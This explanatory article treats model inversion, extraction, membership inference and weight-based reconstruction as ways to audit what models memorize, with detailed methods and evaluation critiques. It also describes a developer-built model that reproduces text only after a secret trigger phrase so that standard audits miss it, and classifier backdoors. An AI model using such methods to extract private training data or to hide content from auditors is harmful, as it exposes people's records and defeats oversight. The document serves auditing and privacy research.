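# Model inversion as an auditing tool for what a model has memorized

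## What would an audit by inversion look for?

Model inversion is a search for the inputs that best explain a trained machine-learning model's outputs or internal numbers, used to learn about the model's training data. Privacy researchers devised it as an attack in the mid-2010s, and several related attacks have followed. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups them all as attacks that run from model to data. An auditor can use the same methods to check what a model has memorized. A hospital, a publisher or a regulator may want to know, without taking the developer's word for it, whether a certain model (the target model) holds patients' records, the text of a novel or instructions for making a weapon.

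### How training data ends up in a model

A model is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model examples, measuring how wrong each output is (the loss), and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, gives each category a probability, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright, uses the example of "once upon a", after which a model whose training data included fairy tales will probably rank "time" first. To generate text, a program adds that token to the input and runs the model again on the result.

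Training can adjust the weights so that a passage from the training data becomes the most likely continuation, token after token, even though no step stores a copy of it. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023 partly over such cases. In one that Cooper and Grimmelmann reprint, GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of an article about New York's taxi trade, omitting one paragraph and making small changes such as "its yellow cabs" for "its signature yellow cabs".

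Most training data does not come out like this, and one factor that sets memorized examples apart is rarity. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives the theoretical explanation. Pictures of birds come in many sub-kinds (species, angles, backgrounds), and a training set will contain exactly one example of quite a few of them. A learning algorithm cannot tell from a single example whether it belongs to an unusual kind that will appear again or is an outlier that never will. If it ignored the outliers, it would also ignore the unusual kinds, which together are common enough to affect its accuracy. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds, 50,000 samples and frequencies that fall off as they do for words in a language. About 17% of the samples are the only one of their kind, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the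 best possible rate of about 15%.

How often a secret is repeated in the training data also affects whether it can be extracted. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) planted email addresses and phone numbers in the data for fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller dataset, and repeated each one between 1 and 50 times. With 10 repetitions, at least half of these secrets came out of two of the four models. A third model reached that level with 50 repetitions. The fourth, whose original training had used differential privacy, a mathematical limit on the influence of any one record, never reached it.

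Memorization also depends on the size of the model and of its training text. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained matching language models with and without book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the training text. The model with 8 billion weights memorized the insertions after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized the same insertions less strongly than those trained on 100 billion.

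### Two meanings of memorization

Researchers use "memorization" to mean either how much difference an example made to the model or whether anyone can extract the example from it. This is why the literature gives both rarity and repetition as causes, though they seem like opposites.

Feldman's formula measures the difference an example made. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and the example numbered $i$, which has input $x_i$ and label $y_i$:

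$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is the trained model, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. The formula uses probabilities because training involves chance, so the same data can yield different models. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5. If 95 of 100 models trained with a blurred photograph of a heron label it correctly, and only 20 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.75. A clear photograph of a sparrow would score close to zero, since the models get it right either way.

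Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, point out that estimating memorization by retraining takes on the order of 1/σ² runs per example for a standard deviation of σ, or about a hundred runs for σ = 0.1. Nobody is going to retrain a large commercial model a hundred times to check one document. Querying the finished model cannot replace this retraining in general, because the answer also depends on how a model trained without the example would behave. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that two training procedures can produce identical models even though the example made almost the largest possible difference in one procedure and almost none in the other.

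An auditor can directly try to get a training example back out of the model. *Retracing the Past* (2025) adopts a definition under which a text is extractably memorized if someone with no access to the training data can construct a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. A tester who has the data can run an easier check by giving the model the true opening of a training text and seeing whether the true continuation follows. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this as discoverable memorization.

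How much a record influences a model and how readily the model reproduces it can move in opposite directions. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, trained 1,000 copies of a small language model on random halves of a set of 1,500 question-and-answer records, some of which had near-duplicates in the set. Including a unique record lowered the model's loss on it by 1.41 on average. For records with near-duplicates, the average reduction was only 0.50, because the other versions already accounted for much of the effect. Yet the model reproduced the records with near-duplicates more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, its answers had an average similarity of 0.36 to the true ones, against 0.07 for unique records, though 0.36 indicates partial resemblance, not word-for-word recovery. Wei and colleagues found a different gap, between lower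 loss and word-for-word reproduction. In one of their larger models, Wikipedia passages inserted four times already had a measurably lower loss, but a test for word-for-word reproduction detected nothing until passages had been inserted sixteen times.

An auditor therefore needs a definition that draws on both. Memorization is information that a model holds about particular training examples and would not hold if it had trained without them. The definition uses the plural "examples" to cover near-duplicates, so the comparison is with a model that trained on none of the versions.

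### Four ways of working backwards

Class inversion starts from a classifier and one of its labels. The tester begins with a blank or random image $x$, keeps the weights fixed, and changes the image step by step to make the loss for label $y$ as small as possible:

$$\min_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with weights θ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. As Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, note, this is ordinary training with the roles swapped, since training holds the examples fixed and changes the weights. If each label in a face recognizer stands for one employee, the search may end in a likeness of that employee. It need not match any photograph in the training set. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, states in its taxonomy of attacks that inversion produces representatives of a class and cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

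Reconstruction tries to recover a particular training example, exactly or approximately. One method uses the model's weights. For certain simple networks, theory predicts that the trained weights are a weighted sum of terms, each from one training example. A tester can then search for a set of images whose terms would add up to those weights. For a small network that sorts images into two classes, the search could recover some of the training images.

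A model that generates text or images can be audited more directly by getting it to output its training data, which is called extraction. In the best-known image case, researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainy, slightly shifted copy of a photograph in its training set. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this with a generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident. Anyone would recognize the character, but no such picture existed to be copied, so the image is not evidence of memorization in this sense.

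In membership inference, the tester already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data, so the test recovers no new data. A common method is to check whether the model's loss on the record is below a threshold. The answer alone can do harm. In NIST's example, the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, so learning that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. Wen and colleagues describe membership inference as a decision problem and reconstruction as a search problem, which is why reconstruction is so much harder.

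Terminology varies among authors. Wen and colleagues, for instance, count class inversion as a kind of reconstruction. "Model extraction" usually means stealing the model itself.

These methods also differ in the access they require. A tester with black-box access can only send queries and see the outputs, which sometimes include probabilities, while white-box access also lets the tester read the weights. Reconstruction from weights needs white-box access, as does class inversion in its basic form. Extraction and most membership tests need only black-box access.

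### What an auditor knows and an attacker does not

Noor and colleagues describe a typical attacker who can query the model and knows the text just before a secret, but does not have the secret, the weights or the training data. If the model outputs a phone number, the attacker cannot tell from the model alone whether it is real. An auditor working with the developer may have the training data, the weights and a list of suspected content, and can look the number up.

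Che and colleagues make the same distinction between attacker and auditor. Both may run identical queries, but only the auditor knows the answer beforehand. They add that the auditor may use the secret to score the result but never to choose the prompts, a condition that is easy to break in practice. The information in the prompts greatly affects the result. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, prompts containing most of a person's biography recovered the missing details with close to 100% accuracy after 16 repetitions, while prompts with only the name did much worse.

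One objection to auditing by inversion is that if the prompt has to carry the content, the model has contributed nothing. The economist Tyler Cowen, mocking the *Times* lawsuit, wrote that with enough squinting and measuring one could find the newspaper's lead article on a toothpick. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) replies that extraction which works only with some prompts shows that the information is unevenly accessible, not that the prompt supplied it. The reply is sound, but an auditor still has to rule out in each case that the prompt supplied the content. Doing so requires a baseline, the rate at which someone could guess the content without the model. A random ten-digit number has a baseline of one in ten billion per guess. A person's nationality may be easy to guess from their name, so a model that gets it right has revealed little about its training.

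An auditor with a list of suspected content can test whether each item was in the training data. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) shows that this amounts to reconstruction when the list includes every training example and the test almost never flags an item the model wasn't trained on. Leaving constants aside, for 1,000 training examples and a 1% risk of error, the theorem uses a list of 100 million candidates and a false-positive rate of about one in ten billion. Ordinary tests have far higher false-positive rates. At a rate of 1%, testing 10,000 documents that the model never trained on would produce about 100 false positives.

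An open-ended search needs no list of targets, so it can find content that nobody suspected. The method in *Retracing the Past* searches for prompts that lead a model to emit training data of any kind. It assumes no access to the training corpus, whereas many earlier attacks assumed access to part of it. But someone still has to check the output against the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

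### Hits, misses and what counts as a match

Take an auditor who tests whether a hospital's language model gives out a patient's phone number. There are four possible outcomes.

| | The model holds the number | The model does not hold it |
|---|---|---|
| **The auditor counts a recovery** | Real hit: the right number comes out, and guessing cannot explain it | False hit: a plausible number comes out that matches nothing in the training data, and a loose matching rule lets it through |
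| **The auditor recovers nothing** | Missed content: the number would have come out with a prompt that the auditor did not try | Correct null result: there was nothing to find |

Membership inference also produces false hits. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagined an auditor testifying in court that a company had trained a model on sensitive data. They found that the tests often flag close neighbors of a training example as well as the example itself, so the company's lawyers could show the court how often the method flags data that wasn't used in training. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) reaches the general conclusion stated in its title, but accepts the recovery of a non-trivial portion of the data as convincing proof.

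Missed content is harder to rule out, because an audit can find nothing even when the model has memorized something. Wei and colleagues inserted chat logs under made-up usernames, then had their models pick the persona behind a username from ten candidates. The models did little better than chance. When the models instead had to pick the username for a persona, the best accuracy was 34%, where chance is 10%. An auditor who ran only the first test would have reported no link. A developer can also hide memorized content deliberately. Che and colleagues built a language model that reproduced a text word for word after one reserved trigger phrase, and the standard audits they ran found nothing. Hiding content this way requires control of the training run, so the concern is dishonest developers rather than accidents.

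What counts as a match depends on the content. Private content is often short and has to match exactly, since a phone number with one wrong digit is a different number. For copyrighted content, Cooper and Grimmelmann look for an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a work, so an auditor has to state how many small differences are tolerable before calling a passage near-verbatim. Dangerous content, such as a synthesis route for a nerve agent, is dangerous in any wording, so a test for verbatim text could miss it. A model might also assemble such content from harmless sources, which would be dangerous but would not be memorization.

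Dangerous content can also be a planted behavior. In a backdoor attack, someone slips altered examples into the training data so that a small pattern, such as a patch in the corner of an image, makes the trained classifier give the wrong label. NIST describes defenses that search for the pattern by optimization, much as class inversion searches for a face. An auditor looking for a backdoor has no list to start from and may not know whether one exists.

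## Can inverting a classifier reveal whom it was trained on?

The first attack called model inversion targeted a formula for dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, and researchers had published simple linear models that predict it from a patient's genes, age, height and medical history. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, ran such a model backwards. Their attacker knows a patient's actual dose and some background, such as age and race, and wants to learn which variant of a gene called VKORC1 the patient carries. The attacker runs each possible combination of the missing details through the model, and gives a combination more weight if its details are common and if the predicted dose is close to the real one. The attacker then guesses the variant with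 the most total weight.

Always guessing the most common variant would be right for 36% of patients, and the attack was right for up to 58%. The attack was only about 3 percentage points less accurate on 853 patients whose records were not used in training. So roughly 19 of the 22 points gained came from a general relation between gene and dose, which the model would have learned from any similar group of patients, and only the other 3 or so came from memorization. The gap between training and held-out patients was small but persisted when the researchers split the data in 100 other ways. For the second gene, the attack was no more accurate than guessing the most common variant.

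A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied model inversion to face recognition in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. With only a person's name and access to the model, they used the probabilities it attaches to its answers to produce a recognizable picture of that person. Song's lecture slides on the attack describe a test with 40 people, in which online workers tried to match a picture to one of five candidates.

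If a recognizer's labels are names, as they were here, the list of labels already reveals whom the model was trained on, and inversion can add only what those people look like. If the labels are numbers, inversion might show what employee 217 looks like. An auditor should therefore look at the labels first.

### Searching an image generator

Changing an image pixel by pixel until the model is confident works badly on larger networks. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, which introduced an attack called KEDMI, explains that an unconstrained search easily gets stuck at a poor solution. Even when the model becomes confident, the image can be useless. Wen and colleagues show images that look like random noise but that a classifier assigns to the intended class with a probability above 0.9.

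*The Secret Revealer* (2020) restricted the search to realistic images, and most of the leading attacks since then do the same. The tester first obtains an image generator that has trained on public photographs, ideally of people who are not in the private data. The generator turns a short list of numbers, $w$, into a picture of a face, $G(w)$, and changing the numbers changes the face. The tester then picks a label $y$, starts from a random $w$, and feeds the resulting picture to the target model $T$. The model returns a probability for $y$. With white-box access, the tester can calculate which small change to $w$ would raise that probability, make the change, and repeat. The full objective is

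$$w^*=\arg\min_w\left[-\log P_T(y\mid G(w))+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(w)\right]$$

The first term is close to zero when the target model assigns a probability near 1 to the picture showing person $y$, and it grows as that probability falls. The second term penalizes pictures that look unrealistic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The picture $G(w^*)$ is the reconstruction.

Later attacks keep this scheme and change its parts. KEDMI trains the generator using labels that the target model assigns to public photographs. PPA uses StyleGAN, a ready-made generator that produces detailed faces. IFGMI also adjusts the generator's internal layers during the search. BREP-MI needs only the target model's predicted labels, not its probabilities.

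The generator is part of the prior, the knowledge that the tester brings to the audit. It makes the pictures much better but the result harder to interpret. It can produce a sharp, plausible face whether or not the target model contains any information about that face, so a realistic picture is not evidence of memorization.

*The Secret Revealer* also proves that more predictive models are more vulnerable to inversion, because the attack exploits the same link between features and labels that makes a model accurate. For the warfarin model, that link was mostly general medical knowledge. A face recognizer, however, can learn what a particular employee looks like only from that employee's photographs. A genuine likeness recovered from it would therefore count as memorization, even though the recognizer needs some such information to work.

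### A second classifier as the judge

Most researchers use a second classifier to check whether a reconstruction shows the right person. They train it on the same private photographs as the target model but give it a different architecture (the arrangement of its layers). If the second classifier assigns the reconstruction to the intended person, the attack counts as a success. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), a survey, describes the success rate as a measure of how much private information the attack has exposed. *MIBench* (2024), a standard benchmark for inversion attacks, also uses this measure.

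The second classifier is meant to reject pictures that merely exploit quirks of the target model, on the assumption that a different network has different quirks. But research on adversarial examples, inputs optimized to make a classifier go wrong, has repeatedly found that those made to fool one network often fool others trained on similar data for the same task.

*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is happening on a large scale. Type I adversarial examples look completely different to a person but keep the old label, whereas the better-known kind look unchanged but get a new one. A false hit in model inversion fits the Type I description, since the classifier labels it as the employee but a person can see that it isn't. The paper is right that the two are mathematically equivalent, but this follows almost directly from the definitions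 and doesn't establish how common false hits are or why the second classifier accepts them.

Their control experiment is better evidence. They ran PPA against a ResNet18 recognizer trained on FaceScrub, a collection of photographs of 530 people, and kept only the reconstructions that failed to resemble the intended person. For comparison, they took an equal number of ordinary photographs of people not in FaceScrub and randomly assigned each a FaceScrub identity. The usual second classifier accepted 89.04% of the failed reconstructions as the intended person and 0.94% of the ordinary photographs as the assigned person. With a different second classifier, the figures were 73.95% and 0.22%. With another attack and dataset, they were 97.55% and zero.

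So a reconstruction can fail to look like someone and still have a very high chance of passing the test. The experiment does not fully establish why. The ordinary photographs showed random people, whereas the search had pushed every failed reconstruction towards the person in question. Some of the failures may therefore contain faint but real traces of the face that a classifier detects and a human viewer does not. A set of lookalikes would have been a harder comparison. The explanation does not matter to an auditor who wants to know whether anyone could recognize the employee, because an unrecognizable picture is a failure even if the second classifier accepts it.

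### How many of the successes are real

Ho and colleagues then rescored 27 combinations of attack, target model, dataset and defense. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model that accepts images as well as text, as the new judge. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the intended person and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person, yes or no.

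For PPA against ResNet18, the usual score is 91.39% and the new judge's is 28.37%. The second classifier accepted 94.58% of the reconstructions that the judge accepted, and 90.09% of those that the judge rejected. The usual score is the sum of the two groups:

$$0.2837\times0.9458+0.7163\times0.9009\approx0.268+0.645\approx0.91$$

Out of 1,000 reconstructions, about 914 count as successes under the usual score, and the judge confirms about 268 of those, or 29%. The score passes 95% of the good reconstructions and 90% of the bad ones, so it barely distinguishes between them.

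The table lists this setup and six others. The last column repeats the calculation for each row. The first five target models were trained on FaceScrub and the last two on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Attack and target model | Images behind the generator | Usual score | New judge | Counted successes that the judge confirms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPA, ResNet18 | FFHQ (photographs from Flickr) | 91.39% | 28.37% | 29% |
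| PPA, MobileNet-V2 | FFHQ | 83.37% | 47.18% | 49% |
| PPA, MaxViT | FFHQ | 79.48% | 30.19% | 32% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% | 35% |
| IFGMI, ResNet18 | MetFaces (works of art) | 72.50% | 1.56% | 2% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | CelebA (other people) | 98.73% | 73.73% | 74% |
| PLGMI, VGG16 | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% | 49% |

The most striking row is MetFaces, whose generator was trained on 1,336 artistic renderings of faces. The judge found almost no resemblance between its output and the people in FaceScrub, yet nearly three quarters of the attacks counted as successes under the usual score.

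The usual score can also rank models in the wrong order. It makes ResNet18 look 8 points more vulnerable than MobileNet-V2, while the judge rates MobileNet-V2 as more vulnerable by almost 19 points. An auditor recommending one of the two for release would choose differently depending on the score.

The choice of measure also changes how effective a defense appears. Transfer learning takes a network already trained on public images, freezes its early layers, and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. For a ResNet101 recognizer, it cut the usual score from 84.69% to 34.17%, but the success rate according to the judge fell only from 28.68% to 25.09%, so most of what the defense removed was false hits. Two other defenses, which remove some of the network's shortcut connections between layers, left the usual score higher than transfer learning did but brought the judge's figure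 below 20%.

The prior matters a great deal even with the new judge. The judge accepted 73.73% of the PLGMI generator's reconstructions when the generator had trained on other people from CelebA, but 48.47% when it had trained on Flickr photographs. The target model, and therefore the information it held, was the same in both cases. A success rate therefore depends on both the model and the generator, and an auditor's readers can't interpret it without knowing which generator was used.

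### Can the new judge serve as ground truth?

The 28% and 29% figures are only as reliable as Gemini's judgments of whether two images match, which Ho and colleagues tested in several ways. On real photographs from FaceScrub, Gemini correctly answered yes for 93.84% of matching pairs and wrongly answered yes for 4.41% of non-matching pairs. On CelebA, the false-positive rate was 8.25%.

Reconstructions are harder to judge than photographs. The researchers had four people label each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Among these, Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people considered a match, but also 22.88% of those that people rejected. The test excludes the 85 on which people disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

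An error rate of that size could change the ResNet18 result considerably. Let $p$ be the true share of good reconstructions, and suppose that Gemini makes errors at the rates measured on the 215 pictures. Its 28.37% then consists of correct and mistaken acceptances:

$$0.9516\,p+0.2288\,(1-p)=0.2837$$

This gives a $p$ of about 8%, or about 27% with the error rates from real FaceScrub photographs. Neither figure is reliable, because the error rate clearly varies with the kind of picture. In the MetFaces setup, Gemini accepted only 1.56% of all reconstructions, so it cannot have wrongly accepted 23% of the bad ones there. But the calculation shows that the true success rate for ResNet18 might be well below 28%.

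The usual score may also be less bad than the main results imply. In another comparison, which used human judgment as the reference, it wrongly accepted 43.70% of the failures, while Gemini wrongly accepted 15.13%. The usual score's rate is still poor, but it is less than half the 90.09% in the ResNet18 example, which used Gemini's answers as the reference.

Ho and colleagues also checked how stable the judge's answers were. Different reference photographs hardly changed the ResNet18 figure, and the newer Gemini 2.5 gave 29.08%. Rewording the question mattered more, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. These checks don't show that the answers are correct, and two versions of Gemini may well share their mistakes. Many of the people in these datasets are celebrities whose faces Gemini has probably seen in training, so it might do worse on the staff of a small company.

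The new judge is accurate enough to show that the usual score is badly inflated, since no plausible error rate could explain the gap between 28% and 91%. But it can't reliably tell whether a particular picture shows a particular employee. To decide that, an auditor should ask several people who don't know which answer to expect, and include pictures of the wrong person among those they see.

### A likeness is not a photograph

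Even if everyone agrees that a reconstruction looks like the employee, it doesn't have to match any training photograph. Nothing in the objective refers to a particular photograph, and the face may combine features from many photographs of the same person.

How much a likeness reveals depends on what the labels stand for. In one of the 27 setups, the model recognizes dog breeds, and the judge accepted 74.58% of the reconstructions. But a convincing image of a beagle reveals nothing about any individual beagle in the training data. *A Sample-Level Evaluation and Generative Framework for Model Inversion Attacks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about medical diagnosis, where each label is a well-known disease and a typical example of it is public knowledge. In such cases the private information is in the individual images, so an auditor has to measure how many of those an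 attack recovers.

The usual score for an inversion attack can't show whom a classifier was trained on. Li and colleagues imagine a training set of five images and two attacks, one that recovers all five and one that recovers the same image repeatedly. Both get a perfect score. Their alternative pairs each reconstruction with the nearest training image and records the distance. Training images that aren't nearest to any reconstruction count as unmatched.

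They tested PPA on a recognizer trained on 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people. The attack succeeded 97.67% of the time by the usual score, but its coverage, an existing measure of how much of the training set the reconstructions come close to, was only 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Against a weaker recognizer, AlexNet, the usual score dropped to 53.96% while coverage fell only to 0.30, so the two measures track different things. Li and colleagues raised coverage to 0.39 for the first recognizer with an improved generator, but most of the training photographs still had no match. The unmatched photographs tended to be more visually complex.

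A match between a reconstruction and a training image is weaker evidence than it sounds, because every reconstruction, however bad, has a nearest training image. The distance between the two therefore matters as much as the pairing. An auditor who reports only the number of matched images could make random noise look like a partial success.

Wen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing ten attacks on the same models, and none reconstructed the training data exactly. An audit tool should work better on models that memorize more, so they also examined whether the attacks do. They trained recognizers on between 1,000 and 20,000 CelebA photographs and measured memorization with Feldman's formula, which compares models trained with and without an example. The average memorization score fell from 1.000 for the smallest training set to 0.301 for the largest.

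Some attacks scored better on FID as memorization fell. FID is a common measure that compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, and a lower number means a closer resemblance. PLGMI's FID fell from 127.7 with the smallest training set to 85.1 with the largest, so an auditor who relied on FID would have concluded that the model with the least memorization was leaking the most. A likely reason is that a model trained on more data learns more about faces in general, which makes the reconstructions as a whole look more like the training set without making any single photograph easier to recover.

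Wen and colleagues got a more sensible answer when they compared reconstructions of the same photograph. They chose 1,000 photographs that were in all six training sets. For each photograph, they took one reconstruction from each of the six recognizers and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which looked most like the original. If training set size made no difference, each recognizer's reconstruction would be chosen about 17% of the time. For PLGMI, GPT-4o chose the reconstruction from the recognizer with the smallest training set 28% of the time and the one from the recognizer with the largest 8% of the time. When the recognizers had first been trained on other people's photographs, the figures were 45% and 3%.

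There is a link between memorization and what inversion recovers, but it is uneven. In the first version of the PLGMI test, reconstructions from the model trained on 10,000 photographs were chosen more often than those from the model trained on 2,000. The comparison also requires choosing one of six pictures, even if all are poor likenesses. And the researchers used the original photographs to select which reconstructions to compare, which an attacker could not do.

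The smallest training set is also a special case because it seems to contain only one photograph per person, so a likeness of the person is almost the same as a copy of the photograph. Removing that photograph would also leave the model with no example of the person, which would explain a memorization score of exactly 1.000. Inversion is therefore most informative about individual photographs when each label has very few of them. If a model was trained on fifty photographs per employee, an auditor should expect inversion to produce a composite of them.

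### Separating the model from the prior

It is still unclear how much of a likeness comes from the target model and how much from the generator. When Wen and colleagues replaced the generator's CelebA training images with Flickr photographs, the stronger attacks performed only moderately worse. This suggests that those attacks do more than reproduce what is in the generator, but the result cannot show how much more, because a less suitable generator also makes the search harder.

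They also put a black square in the corner of some training images and checked whether it appeared in the reconstructions. Two attacks, DeepInversion and the one from *The Secret Revealer*, reproduced it clearly. DeepInversion uses no outside images, so its square must have come from the target model. Several other attacks missed the square, although the model had strongly memorized it. A test like this is worth running before an audit because it shows whether an attack can get any information out of a model, but it doesn't show where the features of a particular face came from.

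For that, the auditor needs a control model that has never trained on the person. Say the audit concerns employee 217. The auditor trains a second recognizer with the same architecture and settings and the same photographs of everyone else, but fills label 217 with photographs of an outsider of similar age and appearance. (Simply deleting the label would leave nothing to invert.) The auditor then runs the same attack with the same generator on label 217 in both models, and a judge compares all the resulting pictures with photographs of the real employee. The leakage is the difference between the two match rates:

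$$\text{leakage}=\Pr[\text{match}\mid\text{target model}]-\Pr[\text{match}\mid\text{control model}]$$

If the judge matches 28% of the target model's pictures to the employee and 20% of the control's, only 8 percentage points are due to training on the employee. The other 20 reflect the generator, the general similarity of faces and the judge's mistakes. If the judge accepts too many matches, it will do so about equally often for both sets of pictures, so subtracting one rate from the other largely cancels the error. None of the 27 setups that Ho and colleagues rescored includes such a control, so even the judge's match rates for them don't measure leakage.

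Training involves chance, so the auditor should train several control models of each kind. That is realistic for a face recognizer, since a training set like FaceScrub's has only about 34,000 photographs, which is tiny by current standards. The auditor also has to make sure that the generator wasn't trained on the employee's public photographs, or it could produce the face without any help from the classifier.

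A claim that the model memorized one particular photograph needs a stricter control. The control model's training data leaves out only that photograph and any near-duplicates, such as other shots from the same session, and keeps the employee's other photographs. If inverting both models produces pictures equally close to the photograph, the audit has found a likeness of the employee but no evidence that the audited model memorized the photograph.

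An outside auditor without access to the training data can't do any of this, but can use people who were not in the training set as a comparison, as the warfarin study did. The auditor collects photographs of people who look like the employee and checks how often the reconstructions match them. If the reconstructions match the lookalikes about as often as they match the employee, the attack has recovered a type of face that many people share.

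## Can training examples be read out of the weights?

Class inversion produces at best a likeness of the training images. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered copies of individual training images from the weights of a small classifier. They did this by approximately solving an equation that contains the training examples, without using an image generator or any other photographs.

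### The weights as a sum over training examples

The classifier sorts images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. It turns an image $x$ into a single number, $\Phi(\theta;x)$, where $\theta$ is the list of all its weights. A positive number means one class and a negative number the other, so the decision boundary is where the output is zero. Researchers describe training examples as being on the margin when their outputs have the correct sign and are the closest to zero.

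Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adds a multiple of each example's gradient to the weights. The gradient, $g(x)=\nabla_\theta\Phi(\theta;x)$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output for $x$ changes with that weight. Once the network classifies every example correctly, the examples far from the boundary have almost no loss left and hardly affect the weights any more. The examples on the margin account for nearly all the later changes, and after enough training they dominate the result. Under certain assumptions, the weights approach a solution, up to an overall scale, of

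$$\theta=\lambda_1 y_1\,g(x_1)+\lambda_2 y_2\,g(x_2)+\dots+\lambda_n y_n\,g(x_n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is the $i$th example, and $y_i$ is its label, 1 or −1. The nonnegative coefficient $\lambda_i$ measures how much the example contributes to the sum. It is zero for every example off the margin, so a search based on this equation cannot recover those examples.

The theorem behind the equation assumes gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, continued long after the network has classified every training example correctly. It also assumes that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Networks made of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged, have this property if they have no skip connections and no bias terms (added constants) after the first layer.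 Many modern architectures have skip connections, later bias terms, or both.

### Searching for the images

An attacker with the weights knows θ and Φ but not the examples or their coefficients. Haim and colleagues start from $m$ random images, at least twice as many as the training set contains, and label half of them 1 and half −1. They then adjust the images and coefficients together to minimize

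$$\big\|\theta-\lambda_1 y_1\,g(x_1)-\lambda_2 y_2\,g(x_2)-\dots-\lambda_m y_m\,g(x_m)\big\|^2$$

plus a penalty for negative coefficients and another for pixel values outside the permitted range. Surplus images do no harm, since they can take a coefficient of zero or duplicate other images.

Most of the target models had two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The researchers trained them on 50 to 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such a network has about 4.1 million weights for CIFAR images, and each weight supplies one equation. The pixels of 500 training images are only about 1.5 million unknowns, so there could be enough equations to determine them.

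The search recovered dozens of images from networks trained on 500, and these were slightly noisy but clearly matched particular training images. Its only prior was the permitted range of pixel values, so a picture of a particular truck could not have come from the prior. A close match is therefore much better evidence of memorization than a realistic face from an image generator.

The researchers used the training images to pick out the successes, though. Their 100 runs produced 1,000 candidates each, and some of these 100,000 pictures were just noise. They compared every training image with all the candidates and averaged the closest ones. An outsider without the training images could not sort the candidates this way. In a toy example with 20 points on a circle, the researchers sorted the candidates without the training data, by discarding points with small coefficients and removing near-duplicates.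 The search recovered all 20 points, whereas class inversion of the same network found 7.

*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes and to training sets of 5,000 images. It also removed the need for the unusually small starting weights that the first paper's best results relied on. The paper left the full CIFAR datasets and convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, for future work.

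### Other datasets that fit the same weights

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they could not fully explain why the search finds real training images, since the equation may have more than one solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that without a prior, the equation can have infinitely many solutions.

In a ReLU network, each input turns some units on and leaves the others off, and this combination is the input's activation pattern. The proof relies on the fact that the gradient changes linearly with the input among inputs with the same pattern, so the gradient halfway between two such inputs is the average of their gradients. The split lemma uses this to replace one training point with two points, one on either side of it, that divide its coefficient between them. The merge lemma replaces two points that have the same label and pattern with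 a single point between them.

Take a network with a single unit, $\Phi(x)=v\max(0,wx+b)$, and suppose that $v=w=1$ and $b=0$. For positive $x$, the gradient with respect to $(v,w,b)$ is $(x,x,1)$. A training point at 2 with coefficient 1 therefore contributes $(2,2,1)$ to the sum. Now replace it with points at 1 and 3, each with coefficient ½:

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1)+\tfrac12(3,3,1)=(2,2,1)$$

The contribution is the same, so the weights fit both datasets equally well. Splitting the point into −1 and 5 would not work, because the unit is off at −1, where the gradient is $(0,0,0)$, and the total would be $(2.5,2.5,0.5)$. Merging reverses the first calculation, turning 1 and 3 into 2.

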